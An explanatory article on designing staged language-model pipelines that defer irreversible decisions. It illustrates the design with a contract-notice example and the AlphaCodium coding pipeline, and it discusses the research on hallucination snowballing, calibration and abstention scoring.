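# Staged reasoning in language-model pipelines: easy subtasks first, irreversible decisions last

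## What a staged pipeline is

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that continues text. A staged pipeline is a program that uses a language model to answer a hard question in several steps. It first has the model produce easier intermediate results, keeps more than one possible answer open as those results come in, and settles on an answer only at the end. Designers use this approach because a model that receives a hard question all at once often returns a wrong answer in a confident tone and then generates arguments for it.

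Suppose a firm buys parts under a 60-page supply contract, and its manager asks, "May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March without penalty?" Clause 14 lets the firm leave on ninety days' notice, and clause 15 charges a fee for leaving on less. The firm posted its notice on 29 November, and the supplier received it on 3 December. Ninety days before 1 March is 1 December (February has 28 days that year), so the answer depends on whether the ninety days run from posting or from receipt. Under a passage on page 52, in a part of the contract about correspondence, a notice takes effect when it reaches the other party. The right answer is therefore no, because the notice arrived two days late.

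### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. A token averages about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

To write a reply, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given all the text so far. *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025) writes this probability as P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position t. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

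A model's context is the text it takes as input when producing the next token. For the contract question, this includes the instructions, the 60 pages, the question and whatever the model has already written in reply. If the reply opens with "Yes", that word becomes part of the input for every later token, alongside clause 14, and a likely continuation is a reason for that answer. The model doesn't go back and delete the word. If "Yes" is wrong, the model may still write "on reflection, no" later, but it may also make further false statements that fit the first one, an effect called snowballing.

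Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* distinguishes what a model learned in training from what is in its context. No model was trained on this firm's contract, so accurate information about page 52 has to come from the context. Without it, a model can only rely on what contracts usually contain. The tutorial also explains that each turn of a conversation sends the whole context again. A program that calls a model several times can therefore choose what the model reads in each call, and staged pipelines depend on this.

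To pick a token from the probabilities, the software can either always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a strip cut into pieces, one for each token and sized by its probability. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts the probabilities before the draw by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If "Yes" has probability 0.6, "No" 0.3 and "Possibly" 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

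Temperature affects how widely the software explores the model's distribution but doesn't change what the model knows, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) points out. If the model's answer is wrong, a low temperature makes it repeat that answer more consistently. Sampling the same question several times can produce different answers to compare. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, from the documentation for the Nette web framework, warns that the newest Claude models, and OpenAI's from GPT-5.1 on, reject requests that set a temperature, and that Gemini silently ignores the setting. A designer who relies on temperature for variety should first check that the setting has an effect.

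### Written reasoning and hallucination

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model because its output becomes its input. Once the model has written "ninety days before 1 March is 1 December", it can compare 3 December with that date. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought. A reasoning model is one trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers.

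Some of that text comes after the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model favoured as it reasoned through a task with moves such as right and down. The preference changed six times on average before settling, typically around the middle of the written reasoning. Even when the probability of the eventual action was already above 0.9, there was still a 9% chance of at least one later switch. A commitment is the point at which a model or a pipeline settles on one answer and builds on it. Reasoning can follow a commitment as easily as precede it, so the length of an explanation is poor evidence that the model weighed anything.

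From here on, "hallucination" means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Citing a clause 14.6 that the contract does not contain is a hallucination. So is a false step in an explanation, such as "ninety days before 1 March is 15 December", even if every cited clause is real and the final answer is right. This wide definition suits pipelines because an invented clause and a wrong subtraction do the same damage to the steps that follow. A reading that the model offers as one of two possibilities is not a hallucination if it proves wrong, because the model did not present it as fact.

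### From one question to five stages

A direct question is a prompt that immediately asks for the final answer to a problem that needs several steps. A pipeline is a program that calls a model several times and passes results from one call to the next. Each step is called a stage and has its own question and output. Here is the manager's direct question beside a five-stage pipeline.

| Step | What the program sends to the model | What should come back |
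|---|---|---|
| Direct question | All 60 pages, the dates of the notice, and "May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March without penalty?" | Yes or no, with reasons |
| Stage 1: find clauses | All 60 pages, and a request to copy out every passage on ending the contract, notices and fees | Clauses 14 and 15, and the passage on page 52 |
| Stage 2: extract dates | Those passages and the dates of the notice, and a request to list every date and period with its origin | 29 November, 3 December, 1 March, ninety days |
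| Stage 3: list readings | The passages and dates, and a request for every way in which the ninety days could run | From posting; from receipt |
| Stage 4: check each reading | One reading at a time with the passages, and a request for the words that support or contradict it | Page 52 rules out posting |
| Stage 5: answer | The surviving reading and the dates, and the manager's question | No: the notice arrived two days late |

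The two readings in stage 3 are candidates, possible answers that the pipeline keeps until a later stage chooses among them. A checker is the test, source text, second model call or person that accepts or rejects an intermediate result. In stage 4, the checker is a model call that compares each reading with the contract's wording. If the checker accepted both readings, the program could abstain, which means returning "not known" instead of a guess.

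A reasoning model may go through the same five steps inside a single reply. But with separate calls, the program can stop between steps, test a result, throw it away, and decide what the next call will read. This takes five calls instead of one and adds some new ways to fail. If stage 1 misses page 52, every later stage runs smoothly on a bundle that lacks the decisive passage.

A question is high-stakes, in the sense used here, if all later output depends on its answer, regardless of how much money is involved. Even in a contract for paper clips, "Do the ninety days run from posting or from receipt?" is high-stakes, because the count of days, the fee and the advice to the manager all follow from the answer. The supplier's postal address may matter a lot to the firm, but it isn't high-stakes in this sense because an error in it doesn't affect the rest of the analysis.

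### Two design rules

The outline follows two rules. The first is to do easy subtasks before hard ones, so that the context already holds the material for answering the hard question when the model reaches it. The second is to delay irreversible decisions, meaning those that later stages cannot undo. Designers often state the two rules together, as Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman (2024) did in *Code Generation with AlphaCodium* for a pipeline that writes computer programs, but a pipeline can follow either without the other.

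A pipeline can follow one rule and break the other. If stage 3 returned only the reading that looked most natural, the work would still run from easy to hard, but the pipeline would have discarded the correct reading before testing it. If the program instead began by asking for three complete legal opinions on the manager's question and kept all three to the end, it would lose no alternatives, but the model would face the hardest question first, with nothing prepared. The rules can also conflict, since sending the supplier a letter that ends the contract is about the easiest task but belongs last.

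### Three kinds of irreversibility

"Irreversible" covers three situations, and they call for different precautions.

Within a single call, a model cannot remove an answer already in its context and can only write more after it. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses the term premature commitment only for the harmful case, where settling early on one interpretation "forecloses useful revision". Nothing crashes, and the work can look coherent throughout even though it is built on a wrong first interpretation. The model's inability to remove text is the mildest kind of irreversibility for the surrounding program, which can start a new call and leave that text out.

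An alternative may be lost when a stage passes on one candidate and deletes the rest, or, less visibly, when a summary replaces the original text. If stage 1 had reduced the contract to "the firm may leave on ninety days' notice", no later reasoning could recover the rule about receipt. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) gives the irreversible summary as an example of a design that limits later checking. Chat applications do something similar when a conversation outgrows the context and they replace it with a summary. Anthropic warns in its tutorial that this may drop details. A simple precaution is to keep the original passages, with page numbers, where a later stage can fetch them.

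Finally, the pipeline may have acted on the world. Once the firm's letter has been sent, neither a new call nor a stored copy can unsend it. In *FLECS*, a paper on planning programs, Veloso and Stone make the same distinction between simulating a step, which a planner can roll back, and executing it. A draft letter is a simulation in this sense, so a designer can let a pipeline produce any number of drafts, provided a person approves the one that is sent.

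A pipeline has to stop deferring at some point. Liu and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science between actions that improve the evidence for a choice and actions that change the world toward a goal, and they give a standard rule for when to move from the first to the second. Let I be the present evidence, I_e the evidence after a further inquiry e, V(I) the expected value of the decision made on evidence I, and c(e) the cost of the inquiry. The rule is to pick the inquiry with the largest E[V(I_e)] − c(e), and to commit if none beats V(I). Looking up the passage on page 52 costs a fraction of a cent and can reverse the answer, so the pipeline should do it before committing, but it probably shouldn't reread clause 14 a tenth time. V can't be measured directly, so in practice the designer estimates it.

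### Least-commitment planning

Researchers argued about the timing of decisions decades before language models existed. A planning program receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, proposed leaving the order of steps open to avoid "premature commitments", a policy called least commitment. Stefik (1981) recounts in *Planning and Meta-Planning* that Sacerdoti's program NOAH solved some problems that had troubled HACKER, an earlier program that guessed first and repaired its plans afterwards. Stefik's own program, MOLGEN, planned gene-cloning experiments and combined the two approaches. It put off any decision that the known constraints did not settle, guessed only when it could do nothing else, and undid a guess when the plan ran into contradiction.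 Later work found limits to the benefits of delay. Minton, Bresina and Drummond, in *Total-Order and Partial-Order Planning*, proved that a planner that leaves the order open never has more plans to search than a comparable planner that fixes it, and may have exponentially fewer, but in one domain the efficiency gain vanished under a different search method. Veloso and Stone found problems on which early commitment was more efficient, because fixing the first steps determines the situation from which the planner plans the rest.

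A language-model pipeline can follow the same policy of deferring decisions that the evidence does not settle, guessing only when the work cannot otherwise continue, and recording each guess so that a later stage can undo it. Stefik could promise that MOLGEN made no wrong moves as long as it deferred decisions instead of guessing, because each step followed from its constraints. That guarantee does not hold for language models, which can hallucinate at any stage, including the easy ones, so a pipeline needs checkers even where it has not guessed.

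*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests how early current models should commit to a plan. In one setting, a model had to reach a coin in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connected. Bold versions assumed the missing connections and planned the whole route at once, while cautious versions planned only as far as they had seen. Both solved about equally many problems. The cautious versions made far fewer failed attempts, while the bold ones needed about 40% fewer model calls if they had received reliable statistics about the layout, and saved little without them. In the other setting, a set of household tasks, the pattern held when the model wrote the plan itself, but the bold version also failed less often when the model wrote a formal description for a separate planning program. Huang and colleagues recommend late commitment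 where failure is costly and the setting unfamiliar. Their simulator let a model bump into a wall and try again, so a version could fail often and still solve as many problems. An irreversible action, such as sending a supplier a letter ending the contract, can't be retried in this way.

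## Recognising a question that invites a confident error

The tone of a model's answers is a poor guide to which ones are doubtful, and so to where a pipeline needs stages. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged, using a softening word such as "possibly", in only 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was also weak evidence about any single answer, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites a 2023 experiment in which models rated their confidence in their own explanations at 94% on average, whatever the quality of the explanation.

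Examining the question before any model answers it is more useful. A confident error is likely when the prompt demands a verdict before any reasoning, when the verdict requires more successive steps than a model can perform while producing one token, when the context already contains the model's own mistakes, or when a guess is rewarded more than "not known". The manager's question about the supply contract can meet all four conditions.

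### A verdict before any reasoning

English speakers usually answer a yes/no question with "Yes" or "No" before giving their reasons, and language models have learned to do the same. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of answering in this order, using three sets of 500 questions to test GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, both long superseded.

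| Set | Example | Right answer to all 500 | False support that GPT-4 gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is 10733 prime? | Yes | It equals 3 × 3577 |
| Senators | Did any US senator for New Hampshire attend the University of Pennsylvania? | No | John P. Hale did (he went to Bowdoin) |
| Flights | Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from B to E? | No | A route using a flight that is not on the list |

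GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, and both models justified every wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model in a new session about only the false claim in its justification, for instance whether 10733 is divisible by 3. GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of its own false claims and ChatGPT 67.37%.

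So GPT-4 could usually do the division, and it wrote the false factor to fit the "No" already in its context. Zhang and colleagues named this snowballing. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, attribute it to association, in which words already in the context raise the probability of words that accompanied them in the training data. When they added a sentence about *The Lion King* to a passage about an unnamed singer, the open model OLMo-7B became more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film.

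GPT-4's 16.6% is far below the 50% that random guessing would have scored. This is partly because every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model that tends to open with the other answer fails almost the whole set. The 87% isn't affected by this, but it covers only false claims and doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have rejected a true one.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question eliminated errors on the senator questions and cut error rates to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But 94.90% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false step that it could recognise when asked separately. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when the list had two, and then built its route on the invented third. Sometimes a model reached the right answer through invalid steps. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference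 with the original prompt, because a "Yes" chosen by sampling constrains the rest of the reply as much as a "Yes" chosen as the most probable word.

A question can invite a confident error when a natural reply would begin with the verdict, because the model then commits to an answer before working it out. "May this firm end its supply contract on 1 March without penalty?" calls for "Yes" or "No" as the first word, while "Which passages say when a notice takes effect?" does not. An output format with the verdict in its first field creates the same problem for any question. Reasoning models largely avoid this, though they can still settle on an answer early.

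### More steps than one token allows

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and a harder question doesn't add any. A calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one can therefore require more sequential steps than the layers can perform. Writing the steps down gets around this limit because each new token brings another pass through the layers.

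Zhang and colleagues rest this argument on Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem that a transformer producing a single token can't solve any problem outside a class called TC0. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length, provided the layers can widen as the input grows. The class includes adding a list of numbers, but almost certainly not deciding whether a series of flights connects two cities. If it included the flight problem, it would also include every problem that a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which most theorists believe is false. Testing for primes could belong to TC0 only if it too could be done with that little memory.

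The argument covers one token, not a written chain of thought, and assumes that the network does its arithmetic with limited precision. It also depends on a conjecture about the flights and the primes. It applies only to problems above a certain size, and a map of 14 cities may be small enough to fit into a large model's layers. It does not apply to the senator questions, which require a search through remembered people rather than a long chain of steps. The theorem shows that a limit exists, but a designer needs to know where it lies in practice.

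In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how many numbers a model could add. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words, and the model has to add up the numbers for some of those words. When models had to answer at once, none managed more than six words with at least 80% accuracy, including DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and Kimi K2, with about a trillion. Reasoning models managed many more: 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5.

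In theory a model could add the numbers in parallel, so TC0 doesn't explain the limit of six words. These models had not learned to do everything that a single pass allows. Newer models may manage more, and a designer can check by testing the model in use on a similar task.

The important measure is a question's depth, meaning how many results depend on an earlier result. Sixty pages make the contract question wide, because the model has a lot to search, but its depth comes from a short chain of steps. According to page 52, a notice counts from receipt, so the relevant date is 3 December. That is later than 1 December, so the fee under clause 15 applies. The chain has fewer than six steps, but the model has to find the passages first, and each step is much less clear-cut than looking up a number and adding it.

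### Errors that lead to more errors

In snowballing, a new falsehood builds on a particular earlier one. Sinha and colleagues found a broader effect, self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors in the context raise its error rate, even on steps that don't build on them.

In the conversational version of the addition task, each turn supplied one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The context included the dictionary of numbers and complete instructions, so the model needed no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns even for Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test.

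Part of that decline occurs because even a small constant error rate adds up over many steps. But the error rate per turn was rising too. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't count against later turns.

The rise could have come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But the more errors the history contained, the worse these models did on the next sum. This is probably because a transcript full of wrong totals is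 most likely to continue with another wrong total, and larger models are better at predicting likely continuations.

Qwen3 reasoning models with thinking switched on, by contrast, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Asking an ordinary model for a chain of thought did not give the same protection. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards correct results over likely continuations, and the software drops the thinking text from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. In the thinking text they inspected, the models didn't refer to their earlier answers.

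For models without thinking, deleting old turns from the context also reduced the effect, while telling the model to check its own answers did not fully remove it. A pipeline can delete old turns between calls. Keeping a running sum is very different from reading a contract, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in tests where models act as agents, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

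Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for a similar effect in ordinary prose. Qwen3 models of four sizes wrote long factual answers on 401 topics, and a Claude model with web search marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then compared the risk of an unsupported claim directly after a supported one with the risk directly after an unsupported one. A model that knows nothing about a topic would make a run of errors without any snowballing, so the main comparison uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim.

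| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Risk after a supported claim | Risk after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

In models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, one unsupported claim raises the risk of another by about 20 percentage points, whatever the model's size. Larger models make fewer unsupported claims, whether or not they have already made one. Because their starting risk is lower, the same increase produces a higher ratio between the two risks. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in bigger models, but the 20-point increase is a more useful summary for a designer than "big models are less reliable".

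Hard facts may cluster within a subject, which could still explain part of the pattern. The facts about a scientist's childhood, for example, may all be obscure. But Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing, using a larger model from the same family as a reference. Where the two models diverged strongly, the program adjusted the smaller one's token probabilities to make the divergence less erratic. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. This suggests that the tokens already written contribute to later unsupported claims, but the method isn't a practical remedy, since anyone who can run the larger model could ask it the question instead.

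The two papers tested different things, so they may seem to disagree about whether current models have this problem. Chakrabarti ran every model with thinking off and excluded written reasoning. In that condition, Sinha and colleagues also found that errors lead to more errors and that making models larger doesn't fix this. Only Sinha and colleagues tested thinking models, and they did so on sums. Neither experiment covers a reasoning model writing a long factual report, where the model can't start afresh between sentences.

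The risk of self-conditioning shows in the context, not in the question. A question that opens a new session carries no such risk, but the same question does at the end of a long conversation or in a stage that reads unchecked output from earlier stages.

### What a model's own uncertainty reveals

Some detectors look for hallucinations by measuring the model's uncertainty. A common measure, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and computes −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if ten answers to the contract question split evenly between "yes" and "no", and zero if all ten agree. A high value suggests that the model's answer is a guess.

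Chakrabarti found that this signal weakens when it is most needed. On the unsupported claims that followed directly after a first one, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower than on the first one itself, though the later claims were nearly four times as numerous. The explanation uses a comparison with the reference model. For each token x that the model might write next, let p_M(x) be the model's probability and p_O(x) the reference model's, and let δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x) be their disagreement. Averaged over the model's own choices, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

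E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first part measures how far apart the two models are on average, and the second measures how unevenly they disagree from token to token. A detector that has access only to p_M can't compute the second part, because it depends on p_O. After a first unsupported claim, the model's own uncertainty fell by half within a single token, while the uneven disagreement took three to five tokens to halve. Once a false claim is in the text, sentences that fit it are easy to predict, so a detector scores them as confident.

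Asking the model again doesn't necessarily expose the error, because a model that makes the same early mistake every time will give the same wrong answer every time, and the agreement will look like confirmation. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tracked the uncertainty of token probabilities through written reasoning on mathematics, science and programming problems. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, an opening stretch of the reasoning predicted a wrong answer better than the whole text did. They interpret this as the model locking on to a wrong path early. In the other nine, uncertainty built up throughout. The opening's advantage as a predictor was small, and in most of the 14 cases chance could account for it.

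Agreement is still the better of the two signals. On graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 samples scored 0.78 at predicting failure, where 1 is perfect, while token uncertainty in a single run scored about 0.42. Combining the two added at most 0.045. Token uncertainty also requires probabilities that some companies don't provide. When Thoria and colleagues ran their tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and Claude models gave none.

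Disagreement between samples is a reason to split a question. Agreement doesn't show that it is safe to ask the question directly, because every sample can rest on the same mistaken assumption. A model that always counts the ninety days from posting will answer the manager "yes" ten times out of ten.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Part of the cause is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can't use patterns in language to work out a birthday that appeared only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only this phase to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

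Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even one in 365, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

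The remedy is to charge for errors. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "not known" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs a penalty L. The expected score of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p > L/(1 + L). To make a model answer only above a chosen confidence t, set t = L/(1 + L) and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 50% calls for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3, and 90% for 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for the 75% threshold.) If wrong advice about the contract would do the manager nine times as much harm as right advice would do good, a model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 and should abstain.

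*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scoring matters. On a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores about −5.

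This account of incentives is an argument about how developers choose and tune their models, not a measurement of any training run. It also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. GPT-4 could usually reject its own false factors in a separate session, so they were not guesses about unknown facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning.

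Models also guess at what a question means. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that left out something needed to answer them, such as which person or thing they were about. When models answered such a question anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and they stated an assumption or mentioned the gap first in only 27 of 471 attempts. The contract question has this kind of gap. A model that doesn't connect clause 14 with page 52 has to pick a starting point for the ninety days, and it probably won't tell the manager that it did.

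### Telling the model what an error costs

If guessing is a response to incentives, stating the penalty in the prompt might reduce it. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the same 4,326 questions. The prompt stated the credit for abstaining, which changes the best strategy in the same way as a penalty for errors.

The models abstained more as the stated credit rose, with one exception. At the equivalent of a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Claude (0.07 to 0.14) and Gemini (0.43 to 0.46). But the models didn't adjust enough. At the equivalents of penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Adding a simple check worked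 better than the instruction alone. The surrounding program asked for two independent answers and abstained if the model judged them inconsistent, which raised GPT-5's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.18 to 0.30.

Telling a model to be cautious in general terms has a weaker effect. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) compared a cautious framing with one that stressed competence, on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. Under the cautious framing, the model hedged more and made fewer confident mistakes, and its accuracy rose modestly when it reasoned at length. Under the competence framing, it gave shorter answers and made more confident errors. The paper attributes both results to a change in style, not ability.

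An alarmed tone in the prompt may even backfire. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user's wording more anxious. A prompt for the contract question should therefore give the penalty for an error and the value of "not known" as numbers, and leave out any warning that the firm's future depends on the answer. Even then, the designer shouldn't rely on the model to apply the threshold correctly.

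### A checklist for the contract question

A designer can make these checks without calling a model. If any answer is "yes", a direct question is worth reconsidering. The designer needs to repeat the third check for every stage that reads earlier output.

| Check | The manager's question |
|---|---|
| Would a natural reply begin with the verdict? | Yes. It begins with "Yes" or "No", unless the model reasons first. |
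| Does the verdict depend on a chain of results? | Yes. The rule on receipt determines which date counts, that date determines whether the notice was late, and lateness determines the fee. |
| Does the context contain unchecked answers from the model? | Not in a new session. It does if the manager asked about notice periods earlier in the conversation and the model replied that they run from posting. |
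| Does the question leave something out that could change the answer? | Yes. Neither the question nor clause 14 says when the ninety days begin. |
| Is a guess the best reply under the prompt's rules? | Yes. The prompt neither offers "not known" as an answer nor puts a price on a wrong one. |

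## A complete example: the AlphaCodium pipeline for programming problems

AlphaCodium is a pipeline that solves programming-contest problems. Ridnik and colleagues built it at CodiumAI, a company that makes tools for programmers, and published it in January 2024. It follows both design rules, doing easy subtasks first and making irreversible decisions last. Other researchers have since rerun it and tested some of its parts. Unlike the contract pipeline, it produces answers that a computer can check, by running the program and comparing what it prints with the correct output.

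The problems come from CodeContests, a collection that Google DeepMind assembled from contest websites such as Codeforces. Each problem has a long description and a few public tests, which pair an input with its correct output. A solution counts as correct only if it also passes about 200 private tests that are not available to the pipeline.

In one of these problems, a city is a grid of points, and some points have a telephone pole. The program must work out the squared straight-line distance from each point to its nearest pole and print the sum. In this public test, the grid has three rows and three columns, with poles in the two top corners:

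```
2 2
101
000
000
```

The correct output is 18. The first line gives two numbers, n and m, but the grid has n + 1 rows and m + 1 columns. Models easily overlook a detail like this in a long description.

### The eight stages

For this problem, Ridnik and colleagues print only the output of the first stage. The other outputs in this table are invented examples.

| Stage | Output for the telephone poles | Use in later stages |
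|---|---|---|
| Reflect on the problem | Bullet points on the goal, input, output and rules | Background in the prompts for harder stages |
| Explain the public tests | The three rows contribute 0+1+0, 1+2+1 and 4+5+4, which makes 18 | Confirms how to measure distance |
| Propose two or three solutions in words | A: compare every point with every pole. B: find the nearest pole within each column, then combine the columns. C: count steps along the grid from the poles | Candidates for ranking |
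| Rank the solutions | B, A, C | The order in which to try them |
| Write six to eight more tests | Grids with one pole, narrow grids and large grids, each with an expected output | Checkers for the code |
| Write the first code | A program that follows B | A base for repairs |
| Repair against the public tests | A program that prints 18 | A better base, and the first tests that later repairs must still pass |
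| Repair against the generated tests | The final program | Submission |

Even the easy first stage can introduce an error. The first bullet of the printed reflection correctly gives the grid's size as (n + 1) × (m + 1), but a later bullet refers to "the size of the grid (n, m)". A program that followed the later bullet would read only two rows and two columns of the public test and print 4. Running the public test exposes the mistake, but a pipeline that used only written reasoning might leave it in the final answer.

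The stage that writes the first code doesn't need to produce a perfect program. It picks a proposed solution, writes the code and runs it on some of the tests, then repeats this until a program passes or the attempts run out. If none passes, the pipeline keeps the one whose output came closest. For a single number, closeness is the distance from the correct value. This rule can keep a program that is almost right, but it can also favor one with the wrong method. On the public test, where the correct value is 18, solution C would print 24, which is 6 away, while a sound program that misread the grid's size would print 4, which is 14 away, so the pipeline would keep solution C even though its method is wrong.

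Passing earlier results forward can help a model write better code, but the added text can also lead it to miss details of the problem. In the questions and answers that accompany their code, Ridnik, Kredo and Friedman report that the models began to ignore some information once the context exceeded about 4,000 tokens, half its maximum length.

### Ranking without elimination

AlphaCodium puts off decisions in three ways. In the simplest, Ridnik and colleagues have the model rank candidate solutions by correctness, simplicity and robustness, and the most efficient solution need not come first. The program tries the top-ranked solution first and can still try another if its code fails.

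Keeping a candidate doesn't show that it is correct. The prompt asks the model to explain why each proposed solution is correct, so the model also defends solution C and may base its ranking on that defence. Running the code eventually separates A and B from C.

### Regenerating instead of asking for a verdict

Some generated tests have the wrong expected output. AlphaCodium has the model rewrite the tests, correcting any wrong outputs, instead of asking it "Is this test correct?" Ridnik and colleagues call this double validation and found it more effective than the yes/no question, but they give no figures. The equivalent in the contract pipeline is to ask the model for the list of dates again with any errors corrected.

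Regenerating a test may work better than asking a yes/no question about it, because the model can redo the calculation instead of giving a verdict before any reasoning. But the old answer is in the context, and the model may copy it. A direct question can also work in a new session, as it did for GPT-4 in the snowballing experiments. A designer can compare both methods on a few dozen outputs with known errors.

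### Test anchors

When a program fails a generated test, either the program or the test may be wrong. Ridnik and colleagues found that asking the model which one was at fault often produced hallucinations. AlphaCodium instead assumes that the program is wrong and asks for a repair, but accepts the repair only if the new version still passes every test the program has already passed, known as the test anchors. The pipeline runs the public tests first because they are certain to be correct, then the generated tests from easy to hard, so that it has some anchors before it reaches the doubtful tests.

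An invented run shows how an anchor blocks a bad repair.

1. The first program misreads the grid's size and prints 4 on the public test instead of 18. The model corrects the size, the program prints 18, and the public test becomes an anchor.
2. A generated test has a grid of two rows and two columns with a pole in one corner, and an expected output of 4. The program prints 4, so this test becomes an anchor too.
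3. Another generated test has a grid of three rows and three columns with a pole in one corner. The correct output is 30, but the model counted steps along the grid when it wrote the test, so the expected output is 48. The program prints 30 and fails.
4. Asked for a repair, the model changes the program to count steps. It now prints 48 and passes the faulty test.
5. The pipeline reruns the anchors. The new program prints 24 on the public test instead of 18, and 6 on the small grid instead of 4. The pipeline rejects the repair and keeps the correct program.

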